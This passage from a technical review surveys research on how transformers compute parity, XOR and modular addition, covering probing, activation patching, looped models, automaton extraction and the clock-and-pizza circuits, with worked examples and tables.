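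Within these limits, the model had to learn which two positions each node should read, and it did. It uses its partial parities, since each node gets almost all of its information from its two children. The experiment therefore shows that transformer layers can compute parity through a tree of partial parities when training and architecture impose that structure. It leaves open whether an ordinary transformer would learn the tree without being taught it. Huang and colleagues suggest trainable gates as a next step.

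### When the steps disappear instead

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) removed the written steps from more ordinary transformers, which had trainable feed-forward blocks and no gates assigned to levels. Their tasks include running totals modulo a fixed number, the simplest of which is running parity. They first trained the models to write every intermediate total, then trained them to solve the tasks while writing fewer.

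Most experiments covered 15 to 25 input symbols and used four-layer models. Answer-only training failed. Training with all the steps succeeded, and gradual removal often produced a model that gave the right answer directly. Individual runs either worked, with more than 95 percent accuracy, or stayed near chance. Several choices affected the success rate:

- **Width.** With the total number of parameters held roughly constant, wide four-layer models did better than narrower models with 10 or 25 layers. Even one-layer models could succeed.
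- **Attention heads.** In the parity experiments, more heads of smaller size raised the success rate.
- **Order of removal.** For totals modulo 3, 5 and 7, removing the earliest steps first worked in about a third of runs, while removing the latest first never did. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the second order moves the position of the hardest calculation at every stage, so the feed-forward block has to keep adapting.
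- **The modulus.** Prime numbers were harder than other numbers of similar size. Totals modulo 11 or 13, for instance, were harder to internalize than totals modulo 14, 15 or 16.

A model that moved each written step into its own layer would need about 25 layers for 25 steps, so the shallow models that succeed must work some other way. They could use a tree like Huang and colleagues', which needs only about five layers for 25 bits, but a one-layer model is too shallow even for that.

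Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer model can learn sparse parity in another way. Its attention computes a weighted sum without softmax, and a fixed zigzag function returns 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones. With the relevant bits from the earlier example, the sum behind the final answer changes as the written steps disappear:

| Phase | Sum before the zigzag function | Value on 10010101 | Output |
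|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −x₁ | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −x₁ − x₃ | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −x₁ − x₃ − x₆ | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −x₁ − x₃ − x₆ − x₈ | −3 | 1 |

Each phase adds one relevant bit to the sum. Across the phases, the outputs match the original chain (1, 1, 0, 1), but the finished model computes only the last row. It counts the relevant ones and folds the count line, and the partial parities no longer appear inside it. Huang and colleagues' model also learned from partial parities that were later removed from training, but it kept them in its layers. A model taught the intermediate steps may or may not still perform them once it stops writing them down.

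The one-layer theorem guarantees correct answers on every string, but the trained transformers often did worse on unfamiliar inputs. For parity, Tsilivis and colleagues trained on strings with equal chances of 0 and 1 and tested on strings where 80 percent of the bits were ones on average. At 25 bits, about 0.2 percent of such training strings contain 20 or more ones, compared with about 62 percent of the test strings. Models that wrote out all their steps lost little or no accuracy on the test strings. Many models that answered directly did well on familiar strings but poorly on these. Adding layers helped with parity but not with totals modulo 3 or 5.

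These errors resemble the ones Liu and colleagues found on rare counts. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the feed-forward block has trouble combining many symbols at once. They attribute the theorem's better result mainly to the fixed zigzag function, which gives the model the odd-even pattern for every count in advance.

Instead of gradually removing the written steps, training can mix examples with different numbers of steps. In these experiments, a special token indicated how long the answer should be, so the same model could answer directly or write out the whole chain. Writing out the whole chain restored higher accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Models trained by gradual removal did not regain that accuracy.

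### Loops in place of written steps

Looped transformers get a weaker kind of help, a loop count matched to the length of the string. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) trained a single shared layer on parity, with labels only for the final answer. It read the model's answer after n loops for a string of n bits, as in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. The model trained on strings of up to 21 bits and was right on every 40-bit test string.

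Kaissis and colleagues measured how strongly the training examples influenced each loop's contribution to the answer. On the alternating string 0101…, this influence rose and fell every four loops, and the model's preference for the correct answer followed the same cycle one loop later. The hidden states at the answer position nearly repeated after four loops, with states four loops apart having a cosine similarity of about 0.95. When the researchers sorted these states into four clusters, the model moved through the clusters in an almost fixed cycle.

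Parity needs only two states, but a cycle of four makes sense on this input. The running parity of 0101… repeats 0, 1, 1, 0, so a model that read one bit per loop and tracked both the latest bit and the parity so far would cycle through four different combinations. Other strings would produce other sequences in such a model.

Kaissis and colleagues then tested the clusters as a discrete stand-in for the model's final linear readout, replacing it with a table that assigned each cluster an answer, even or odd. They built the table from 256 alternating examples of 2 to 40 bits. It gave the correct answer for all the alternating strings they tested and for about 93 percent of the ordinary 40-bit test strings.

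The perfect score on alternating strings is weak evidence, because there are only two such strings of each length, or 78 from 2 to 40 bits, and most of them were probably used to build the table. The 93 percent is more informative, since it shows that clusters found on one very regular string also separate odd from even on most others. But the clusters lose some information, because the original readout made no errors on the same test set.

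The stand-in replaced only the last step, after the real model had run all its loops. It shows that the final hidden state falls into clusters that mostly match parity, but not that each loop moves the model between clusters according to the next bit. A stricter test would stop the model halfway through a string and replace its hidden state with one from a cluster of the opposite parity. If the model uses these clusters to compute parity, and the remaining loops process the remaining bits as before, the final answer should flip.

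## Where XOR and parity appear, layer by layer

No linear probe can compute XOR from the raw bits, but a linear probe must succeed after the last layer of any model that answers correctly through a linear output map. Somewhere in between, the odd and even cases become linearly separable. The depth at which this happens and the information in the activations just before it are evidence about how the model computes its answer.

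### A rule with one case missing

Gray trained transformers on a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together by one fixed rule. In Rule 150, a cell's next value is the XOR of its current value and those of its two neighbours. Each row had 101 cells, and a two-layer transformer with 64 numbers per activation predicted four successive updates. A cell and its two neighbours can form eight patterns. Gray chose one, such as 111, and excluded from the loss every cell where it occurred, so the model never received a label for that pattern.

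As in the opening example of 111, the seven labelled patterns point to the wrong answer for the eighth. Giving more weight to the most similar ones doesn't help. If a pattern d flips away has weight rᵈ, with r between 0 and 1, the votes for the correct label minus the votes for the wrong one add up to

−3r + 3r² − r³ = (1 − r)³ − 1.

This is negative for every r above 0 (at r = 1/2, for example, it is −7/8). Gray proves the same for strings of any length, and also for decision trees, which sort strings into groups by fixing some of their bits. Any group with at least one free bit contains as many odd strings as even ones, so without the missing string, most of its group has the wrong label.

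The model gets indirect evidence about the missing case because its prediction for one row becomes its input for the next. Suppose a row contains 0011100. The middle cell sees 111 and should become 1, so the five middle cells should become 10101. If the model predicts 0 for the middle cell, it passes on 10001 instead. In the next row, the cell to the left of the middle then becomes 1⊕0⊕0 = 1 instead of 1⊕0⊕1 = 0. The true pattern around that cell is 101, which has a label, so the earlier mistake raises the loss. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps determine all the missing outputs and that one step determines none.

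The model passes on probabilities instead of rounded bits, so gradient descent can trace an error back to the earlier prediction. In a test on a related rule with five-cell patterns, 8 of the 32 patterns were missing from the training data. Accuracy on those 8 was 96.7 percent with probabilities and 65.5 percent with rounded bits. With a single step, it was 63.1 percent, about what guessing from the overall balance of zeros and ones would give.

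This feedback works much like a delayed label. Success therefore shows that the model did not get the answer from similarity to the labelled patterns, but it could still have learned eight separate cases and used the feedback to fill in the last one. On three bits, a complete table of these cases is the same function as the XOR rule.

Gray counted a run as successful if accuracy on the missing pattern reached 70 percent.

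| Missing pattern | Correct output | Successes after 50 epochs | Successes after 220 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 010 | 1 | 4 of 10 | Not run |
| 011 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 101 | 0 | 4 of 10 | Not run |
| 110 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | | 8 of 80 | 47 of 60 |

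The longer runs covered only the six patterns that had failed completely, so most of the early failures came from too little training. Success still depended on the pattern. Flipping every bit turns the task for 000 into the task for 111, which fits their similar success rates. Gray reports that some models learned a different rule that also fit the feedback.

In the runs that succeeded, accuracy on the missing pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the labelled patterns passed about 85 percent, then rose sharply. Below that level, errors elsewhere in the row obscure the feedback.

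### From separate bits to their XOR

Gray examined the inside of two Rule 150 models, both with 100 percent accuracy on the missing pattern. Linear probes on a cell's activation gave these accuracies:

| Depth | Left bit | Own bit | Right bit | XOR of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 51.6% | 100.0% | 51.5% | 51.6% |
| After the first layer | 75.4% | 100.0% | 75.3% | 56.8% |
| After the second layer | 76.8% | 99.2% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

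The 98.4 percent adds little by itself because it comes after the last layer, so the low figure just before it is more informative. After the first layer, the activation contains some information about all three bits, but hardly any information about XOR that a linear probe can use.

The probe's 75 percent accuracy on the neighbouring bits may indicate what the first layer does. A probe would get exactly this score if attention had delivered only the sum of the two bits. A sum of 0 or 2 determines both bits, but when the sum is 1, which happens half the time, the probe is right only half the time. Parity depends only on this sum and the cell's own bit, so the first layer might place each pattern on the count line and the second might fold that line to separate odd counts from even ones. A probe for the count could test this idea.

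The other tests are harder to interpret. With the logit lens, accuracy was at most 3 percent at the embedding, zero after the first layer and 100 percent after the second. If the test had mixed odd and even patterns, a score of zero would mean that the layer separated them perfectly but with the labels reversed. The scores make sense only if they cover the missing pattern alone, whose correct answer is always the same. An early layer that led to one fixed answer for every pattern could therefore also score zero.

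Removing the first layer cut accuracy to 20.5 percent in one model and 13.1 percent in the other, and removing the second cut it to zero in both. Both layers are therefore necessary, but this doesn't show that either one computes XOR, because a layer that only moves bits would also be necessary.

Gray used activation patching, first flipping the neighbours' bits, which reduced accuracy to about 6 percent, and then restoring activations from the original run. Restoring the embeddings recovered 98.6 percent, and restoring either layer recovered between 98.6 and 100 percent. These results can't locate the computation, because restoring the embeddings gives the model its original input back. Restoring only the target cell's activation would be more informative. A cell's embedding contains nothing about its neighbours, so the first layer at which this restoration worked would show where the cell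 stopped depending on them.

Gray also found "parity neurons" in the second feed-forward block. One had an average activation of 1.00 on odd patterns and 0.00 on even ones, but a neuron that fires only on 100, with an activation of 4.00, would have the same averages. Such a neuron needs only a single threshold on the three bits, and Gray's hand-built circuit for Rule 150 uses four of them, one for each odd pattern. A neuron that fired on all four odd patterns and no even ones would be a stronger finding. Because a neuron applies only one threshold to a linear function of its input, it would mean that parity was already linearly separable before that block.

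A polynomial fitted to the models' outputs does confirm which function they compute. With L, C and R for the left, centre and right bits, XOR equals

L + C + R − 2(LC + LR + CR) + 4LCR.

The pairwise coefficients in the two models ranged from about −19 to −25, and the three-way coefficients were about 43 and 46, close to the required ratio of −2 to 4. The fit had no error, but eight coefficients can fit any function of eight patterns, so Gray claims only that the models compute XOR, not that this is their unique circuit.

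The model can also separate the two answers without its activations forming tidy clusters. For six runs with at least 95 percent accuracy on the missing pattern, Gray trained several simple classifiers on the final activations of labelled patterns and tested them on those of the missing one. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored 94 to 100 percent. Nearest-neighbour accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so in at least one run, activations for the missing pattern lay closest to activations with the opposite answer, although the model answered correctly. The nearest-neighbour classifier compares all 64 numbers, whereas the output map uses one direction. Differences in the cell's own bit, which remains decodable at the end, can therefore outweigh differences in parity when finding the nearest neighbour.

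A two-layer model also has few points at which XOR could suddenly become decodable. Gray proves that one transformer block can compute any rule on three cells, with attention fetching the neighbours and the feed-forward block applying the rule. The first layer could therefore have computed the whole rule, but in both models XOR became decodable only after the second layer.

The rise was more gradual in Gray's other experiment, where a transformer had to identify two operations linking a few integers, including combinations absent from training. In four models, the logit lens's accuracy on the first operation was 0 to 4 percent before the decoder's first layer, 48 to 62 percent after it, and 92 to 95 percent after the second layer.

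### Parity as a step towards a permutation

Deeper models can spread a computation over more layers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies models that track the order of objects through a series of permutations, or rearrangements. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. Different series of swaps can produce the same permutation, but the number of swaps is either odd in all of them or even in all of them. Of the six permutations of three objects, the three single swaps are odd, and the other three (the two rotations and leaving everything in place) are even.

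When permutations follow one another, their parities combine by XOR. If each odd permutation is written as 1 and each even one as 0, the series swap, rotation, swap, swap becomes 1011, and the running parity of that string is the parity of the arrangement after each step. This parity always rules out half of the possible arrangements, leaving three of six with three objects and 60 of 120 with five.

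Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, an open language model with 12 layers. Li and colleagues trained it further on 900,000 sequences of 100 permutations, labeled with the correct arrangement after each permutation. They then compared its activations with four methods a transformer might use. They found no evidence that the models applied one permutation per layer or computed the whole arrangement in a fixed number of layers, though a method for doing the latter exists for three objects. The models fell into two groups instead.

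Some models used what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring blocks of permutations layer by layer, like Liu and colleagues' tree for finite automata. Others used a parity-associative algorithm, which computes the parity of the arrangement in a few early layers and uses a tree to compute the rest.

| | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Where a linear probe finds parity | Only in the last layer, or nowhere | From early or middle layers |
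| Where a linear probe finds the arrangement | For longer and longer sequences with depth | For longer and longer sequences with depth |
| Order of learning | Parity and arrangement together | Parity first, over all 100 steps |
| Errors on longer sequences | Both begin to fail at the same length | Parity stays accurate for longer |

In parity-associative models with three objects, a probe for the arrangement gave the correct one a probability of about 1/3 from roughly the second layer onward. A random guess would give 1/6, and knowing only the parity would give 1/3, because it rules out half of the six arrangements.

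A linear probe can fail to find parity in a model that correctly identifies the arrangement, even though the arrangement determines parity. Suppose the activations for the six arrangements are the corners of a hexagon, with odd and even alternating. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so a linear output map can identify every arrangement, but no single line separates the three odd corners from the three even ones, so a linear probe can't decode parity.

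Patching gave causal evidence for the two groups. Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to a chosen one. In a tree over eight permutations, information about the first permutation reaches the answer through position 2 after the first layer, position 4 after the second and position 8 after the third, so the number of positions they have to restore doubles with each layer. The associative models showed this growth whether or not the change had altered the final parity.

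In parity-associative models, if the change didn't alter the parity, the pattern was the same as in a tree. If it did, restoring part of the sequence beyond the early layers moved the answer towards the right arrangement but left it with the wrong parity, since the model had already computed parity and stored it separately from the rest. This is better evidence that the models use parity than Gray's patching, because the parity-associative method predicts this particular kind of error.

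Patching locates this step around the third to fifth layers, somewhat later than probing does. Parity may become decodable before the model stops using earlier positions for it, and the depth may differ between models. Both groups of models eventually store parity, so patching was needed to show that some compute it separately.

Li and colleagues also looked for attention heads that attend more to odd permutations than to even ones. Two heads in the second layer of a parity-associative model with three objects did so at 90 and 86 percent of sequence lengths. With five objects, the strongest such heads were in the fourth layer, at 84 and 81 percent. No head in the associative models passed 6 percent. Attending to the odd permutations would help a model count them, but the attention pattern doesn't show how the model turns that count into parity.

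In the late layers of parity-associative models with three objects, the six arrangements formed a triangular prism. The three even arrangements lay in one plane and the three odd ones in a parallel plane, so parity had its own direction. The pairing of even and odd arrangements across the planes varied between models. With five objects, parity again had its own direction, but a three-dimensional view couldn't separate all 120 arrangements.

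Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses it. The trees they found in the attention weights, for instance, had redundant and crossing branches.

### What decides which method a model learns

The order of the training data alone could change whether a model learned the associative algorithm or the parity-associative one. Size made little difference among the models tested, some of which had more than 700 million parameters. Architecture and starting weights mattered more. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on language and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

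Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models trained first to predict parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Randomly initialized models always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next item in sequences with uneven, topic-like statistics. This first stage had no effect when the items were uniformly random. Starting with short sequences also had no effect. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

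Parity comes first in the parity-associative models, although transformers rarely learn full parity from a single label at the end of a string. These models got a label after every permutation, and similar training worked for Liu and colleagues on running parity. But associative models generally learned faster and stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did.

Without labels for the intermediate steps, a model may not learn one method for all lengths. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) trained transformers to output only the final product of a series of permutations of five objects, and its results suggest that they learned largely separate solutions for each sequence length. So knowing the layer at which such a model reaches its answer for 10 permutations might not help much in explaining how it handles 20.

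### A correct automaton from a model that fails

Some researchers describe a trained model with an automaton instead of layer by layer. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) extracted finite automata with an output for each state from one-layer transformers. They trained the models on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols, labeled after each symbol with the correct state.

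Their method builds on L*, an algorithm that queries the model on chosen strings. For parity, the empty string gives "even" and 1 gives "odd". The strings 0 and 11 behave like the empty string, and 10 behaves like 1, so L* produces a hypothesis with two states. To check it, the method divides the activations just before the output map into regions, one for each state, and searches for a disagreement, starting with the shortest strings. If one region contains strings that belong to different states, the method splits that region.

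The method recovered the exact two-state parity automaton in two of three runs. But the transformers had not learned parity for long strings. On 100-bit strings, they made their first mistake after 17 bits on average and got 45.8 percent of the last ten positions right. The extracted automata agreed with the transformers on 49.6 percent of those positions, no better than chance.

This mismatch arises because the search can finish after a few short strings when it has only two states to compare. Both successful extractions took less than a quarter of a second. In the third run, the method ran out of time and returned a much larger automaton, which matched the model slightly better. A small automaton can therefore describe the model's behavior accurately on short strings but poorly overall.

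Extracting automata from transformers has revealed errors that ordinary scores miss. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that follow a rule, some of the extracted automata lacked the state for strings that had already broken it. Such a model can still get a perfect score on a common accuracy measure. Parity has no such state, because any string can be extended to make it odd or even. Training only on odd strings made little difference to the results.

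The extracted automaton's states also mean something different for a transformer than for a recurrent network. A one-layer transformer has no stored state to update, so it computes each answer from the input symbols every time. If a researcher replaced its final activation after ten bits with one for the opposite parity, its answer after eleven bits would not change. The automaton's arrows therefore show how the model's answers are related, not the steps it takes to compute them.

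*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) starts from the premise that transformers lack the clear states of a recurrent network. According to Adriaensen and Maene, its method trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracts an automaton from the recurrent network. They object that the resulting states belong to the recurrent network. Their own method divides up the transformer's activations, but only at the last step before the answer, where the states have to be separable anyway.

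### A secret stored before the first layer

A model can represent which inputs matter in one place and how to combine them in another. Learning With Errors, a problem from cryptography, separates the two clearly. A secret string of zeros and ones selects some entries from a list of numbers. The output b is the sum of the selected entries plus a small random error, all modulo a fixed number q. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) describe this version of the problem as subset sum with error.

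With q = 17, the secret 1010 selects 5 and 9 from the list (5, 12, 9, 3), and their sum is 14. If the error is 1, b is 15. With q = 2, the lists are bit strings, and the problem becomes parity on the selected bits with some labels flipped.

Researchers train a transformer to predict b from the list, then try to recover the secret from the model. *Salsa Fresca* (2024) describes doing this by comparing the model's predictions for two lists that differ in one entry. In the example, changing the third entry should shift the prediction, but changing the second should not. This can work even if the predictions are inaccurate, as long as they change with the right entries.

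Saxena and Lauter examined such models layer by layer in *How do Small Transformer Models Learn Hard Math Tasks?* The models almost never predicted b exactly, but the researchers could still recover the secret from them. Exact accuracy is a strict measure because no model can predict the random error and a near miss counts as wrong. Saxena and Lauter used probes and causal interventions to trace the secret to the positional embedding, the learned vectors that encode each entry's position in the list.

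The positional embedding is a natural place for the secret. The secret is the same for every list, so the model can store it in its weights as a property of each position instead of computing it from the input. Saxena and Lauter then added a penalty that pushes the numbers in the positional embedding towards zero, which let them read the secret directly from the weights, without the usual comparison of predictions.

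These models had therefore learned which entries matter but not how to compute the output. Probing for the output would show little in any layer and would miss what they had learned. The amount of training data affects how much such models learn. Alfarano and colleagues found that larger training sets with repeated examples made it possible to recover secrets with more ones. Repetition also helped Paren's transformers learn parity.

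### When a sudden jump hides gradual work

A linear probe's accuracy on parity can jump at one layer even if the model computes parity gradually. The four-layer model that Huang and colleagues trained to compute the parity of 16 bits with a tree of XORs carries out 14 of the 15 XORs in its first three layers. But the parity of either half doesn't help predict the parity of all 16 bits, and a linear probe can't XOR the two halves. A probe for the final answer should stay at chance through the third layer and succeed at the fourth. A model that counted the ones and converted the count to parity in its last feed-forward block would produce the same jump.

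Conversely, averaging can make an abrupt change look gradual. An ideal tree has finished the first 8 of 100 permutations after its third layer, 16 after the fourth, 32 after the fifth, 64 after the sixth and all 100 after the seventh. The answer for a sequence of any given length appears at a single layer, but accuracy averaged over all lengths rises smoothly, as it did for the permutations that Li and colleagues studied.

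To tell whether a transformer computes parity gradually or suddenly, researchers have to look for intermediate results, such as the parities of blocks in a tree or the count in a counting method. Gray probed for single bits and for the XOR of all three, but a test for the XOR of two neighbouring bits after the first layer would show whether that layer had already computed part of the parity.

Li and colleagues' parity-associative models come closest to showing both kinds of computation in one network. Parity becomes available within a few layers, while the full arrangement takes several more. One likely reason is that parity doesn't depend on the order of the permutations, so attention can gather the odd ones from the whole sequence at once. The models compute the arrangement, which does depend on order, by combining the permutations in blocks.

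Some order-dependent results require fewer layers. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) trained four-layer transformers to track three numbers through a series of steps. Step a adds 1 to the first number. Step b adds 1 to the second number and adds the current first number to the third. The inverse steps subtract instead of adding. Four a's followed by four b's give (4, 4, 16), but the reverse order gives (4, 4, 0). The models got all three numbers right about 98 percent of the time at positions 17 to 100. Four layers of pairwise combination can cover only 16 steps, so a simple pairwise tree can't explain this result. Attention could compute the third number in two rounds, first by keeping a running count of the a's and then by adding up the counts at each b.

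## Shapes found in models trained on related tasks

Parity is the smallest case of modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when a sum is divided by a fixed number p. When p = 2, adding two bits gives their XOR, and adding more bits gives the parity of the string. Much of what researchers know about shapes in activations comes from larger values of p, where there are more numbers to form a pattern.

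### Adding by rotation

Suppose p is 5 and the numbers 0 to 4 are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The number 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Adding the two angles gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. A full turn is equivalent to subtracting 5, so this matches 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

A network can do this with coordinates. It stores a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2π/p, and combines two numbers with the identities

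cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

These need products of the two inputs, just as XOR needs x₁x₂. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. It can also use a second circle with the same numbers in steps of 144 degrees, which has frequency 2. For 3 + 4, the scores are:

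| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

A wrong answer that scores fairly well on one circle scores badly on the other, so the correct answer has a larger lead in the sum.

When p = 2, each step is half a turn. The number 0 is at 0 degrees and 1 is at 180, so the circle reduces to two opposite points, with cosines 1 and −1 and sines of zero. Because the sines are zero, the first identity loses its second term and becomes cos(π(a+b)) = cos(πa)·cos(πb), which is parity written as a product of +1s and −1s. A model could therefore compute parity by half turns without any circle in its activations. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained probes for waves of different periods in a language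 model. At period 2 the sine probe was zero everywhere, so they used only the cosine.

### The circle in a trained transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found rotation around circles in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The model was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, memorized them quickly, and generalized to the rest after about 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers had not predicted the circles, but found them by splitting the trained weights into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, and the later parts of the model used five of them.

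On any single circle of 113 points, the correct answer beats its nearest rival by only 0.0015, which explains why the model needs several. Each of the five frequencies takes up two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, and the map from the feed-forward neurons to the logits used almost nothing but these ten directions. Nanda and colleagues then changed the model to see what its answers depended on:

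| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the logits | Rises significantly |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the logits | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions in the feed-forward activations | Falls by 50% |
| Remove only those ten directions | Rises to 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the model did worse than an even guess without the ten directions. The improvements in the third and fourth rows mean that the rest of the activations mostly added noise.

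The same method let Nanda and colleagues follow the circles through training. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the model's performance on its training data depended increasingly on the five frequencies, while its training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what remained of the memorized solution. This measurement requires the finished model's frequencies, so nobody could have used it during training to predict the drop.

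*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends modular addition to sums of up to five numbers, which is closer to computing the parity of long strings. A one-layer transformer that added four numbers modulo 31 also relied on waves. The delay between memorizing and generalizing shrank as the number of inputs grew.

### Clock or pizza

The ablations show that the output depends on waves in a + b, but a network can produce such waves without multiplying. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always gave both inputs the same weight, so its attention could only add their embeddings.

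They call rotation by multiplication the "clock" algorithm. The "pizza" algorithm starts from the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. With p = 5, three pairs have a sum of 2:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 72° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 252° | 0.81 |

Since 72 and 252 degrees are opposite directions, all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc like cuts through a pizza. The network has to recognize the line and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. An absolute value does this, and two ReLU units can compute one. The score for answer c becomes

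|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two inputs are farther apart on the circle, so a pizza network should be less confident for those inputs.

Both algorithms are simple when p = 2. The clock multiplies two signs. In the pizza, the midpoint is at 1 for the input 00, at −1 for 11 and at 0 for 01 and 10, so its absolute value is 1 for even strings and 0 for odd ones. Taking the absolute value folds the count line in the middle. For larger even values of p, pairs with different answers can share a midpoint. On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Parity avoids this problem because every pair whose midpoint is the centre has an odd sum.

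Zhong and colleagues tested the pizza formula by reducing the embedding to a single circle. In the model with constant attention, accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. In the model with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference. With the reduced embedding, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the constant-attention model's logits, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula.

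That model's embedding had three more circles, which worked best on the pairs that the main three handled badly. On their own, the extra circles gave only 16.7 percent accuracy, and they contributed little to the final predictions, so a clear shape can remain in a model that barely uses it. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles were useful earlier in training.

As attention strength increased from one extreme to the other, models switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider models needed stronger attention to switch.

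*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), rejects this distinction. It builds on an earlier finding that the input to a first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts for that neuron and w is a multiple of 2π/p. The paper proves that if φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency together form a flat disc, the same one that the pizza's midpoints fill. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives the clock's circle.

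Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and found the disc in those with either kind of attention. They even found it in a clock model published by Zhong and colleagues, where two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation within one frequency. The torus appeared only in a network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side. In deeper models, the disc often turned into a circle in later layers.

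The first layer provides strong evidence against two separate algorithms, but the evidence that the two kinds of transformer are nearly the same is weaker. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated it and found that the two kinds overlapped but differed clearly on average. The distance between their distributions was 0.78, compared with 0 for identical distributions and 1.35 for the most dissimilar pair of architectures. Some neurons in the models with ordinary attention also contained a wave in a + b before the ReLU, which requires multiplication. The clock and the pizza therefore look more like the ends of a range than two distinct solutions, with most of the trained models nearer the pizza end than the original account suggested.

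Many networks may use neither. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, met their strict test for circular embeddings. Other embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which they did not analyse in detail.

Researchers can also miss a regular shape by looking for it in the wrong coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines multiplication modulo p, which earlier studies had found much less orderly than addition. For p = 5, the powers of 2 leave remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3, then repeat. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so 3 × 4 ≡ 2³ × 2² = 2⁵ ≡ 2 (mod 5). If the four numbers are placed around a circle in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, multiplying by any of them rotates the circle. The paper reports that the trained embedding appears to mix all frequencies when the numbers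 are in their usual order, but needs only a few in the new order.

### When a loop forms during training

Persistent homology detects loops without choosing coordinates. It links every pair of points closer than some distance and gradually increases that distance. Five points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a loop when the distance reaches 1.18 and neighbours connect. At 1.90 every point connects to every other, and the loop fills in. The difference, 0.73, is the loop's persistence. Accidental loops usually fill in soon after they appear. When p = 2, only two points remain, so there is no loop to detect.

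Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, measured the persistence of loops in the embeddings of two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197. For modulo 197, the persistence of the most prominent loop stayed near 0.08 while the model memorized its training data, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as test accuracy jumped, whether the jump came early or late. An MLP showed a larger rise, to about 0.3 in the embedding and as much as 0.5 in its third hidden layer.

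To test whether long training alone produced the loop, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. Models with up to 10 percent of their labels shuffled still generalized and formed loops. With 20 percent or more, the models did not generalize within the 60,000 training steps, and the link between the loop and generalization no longer held.

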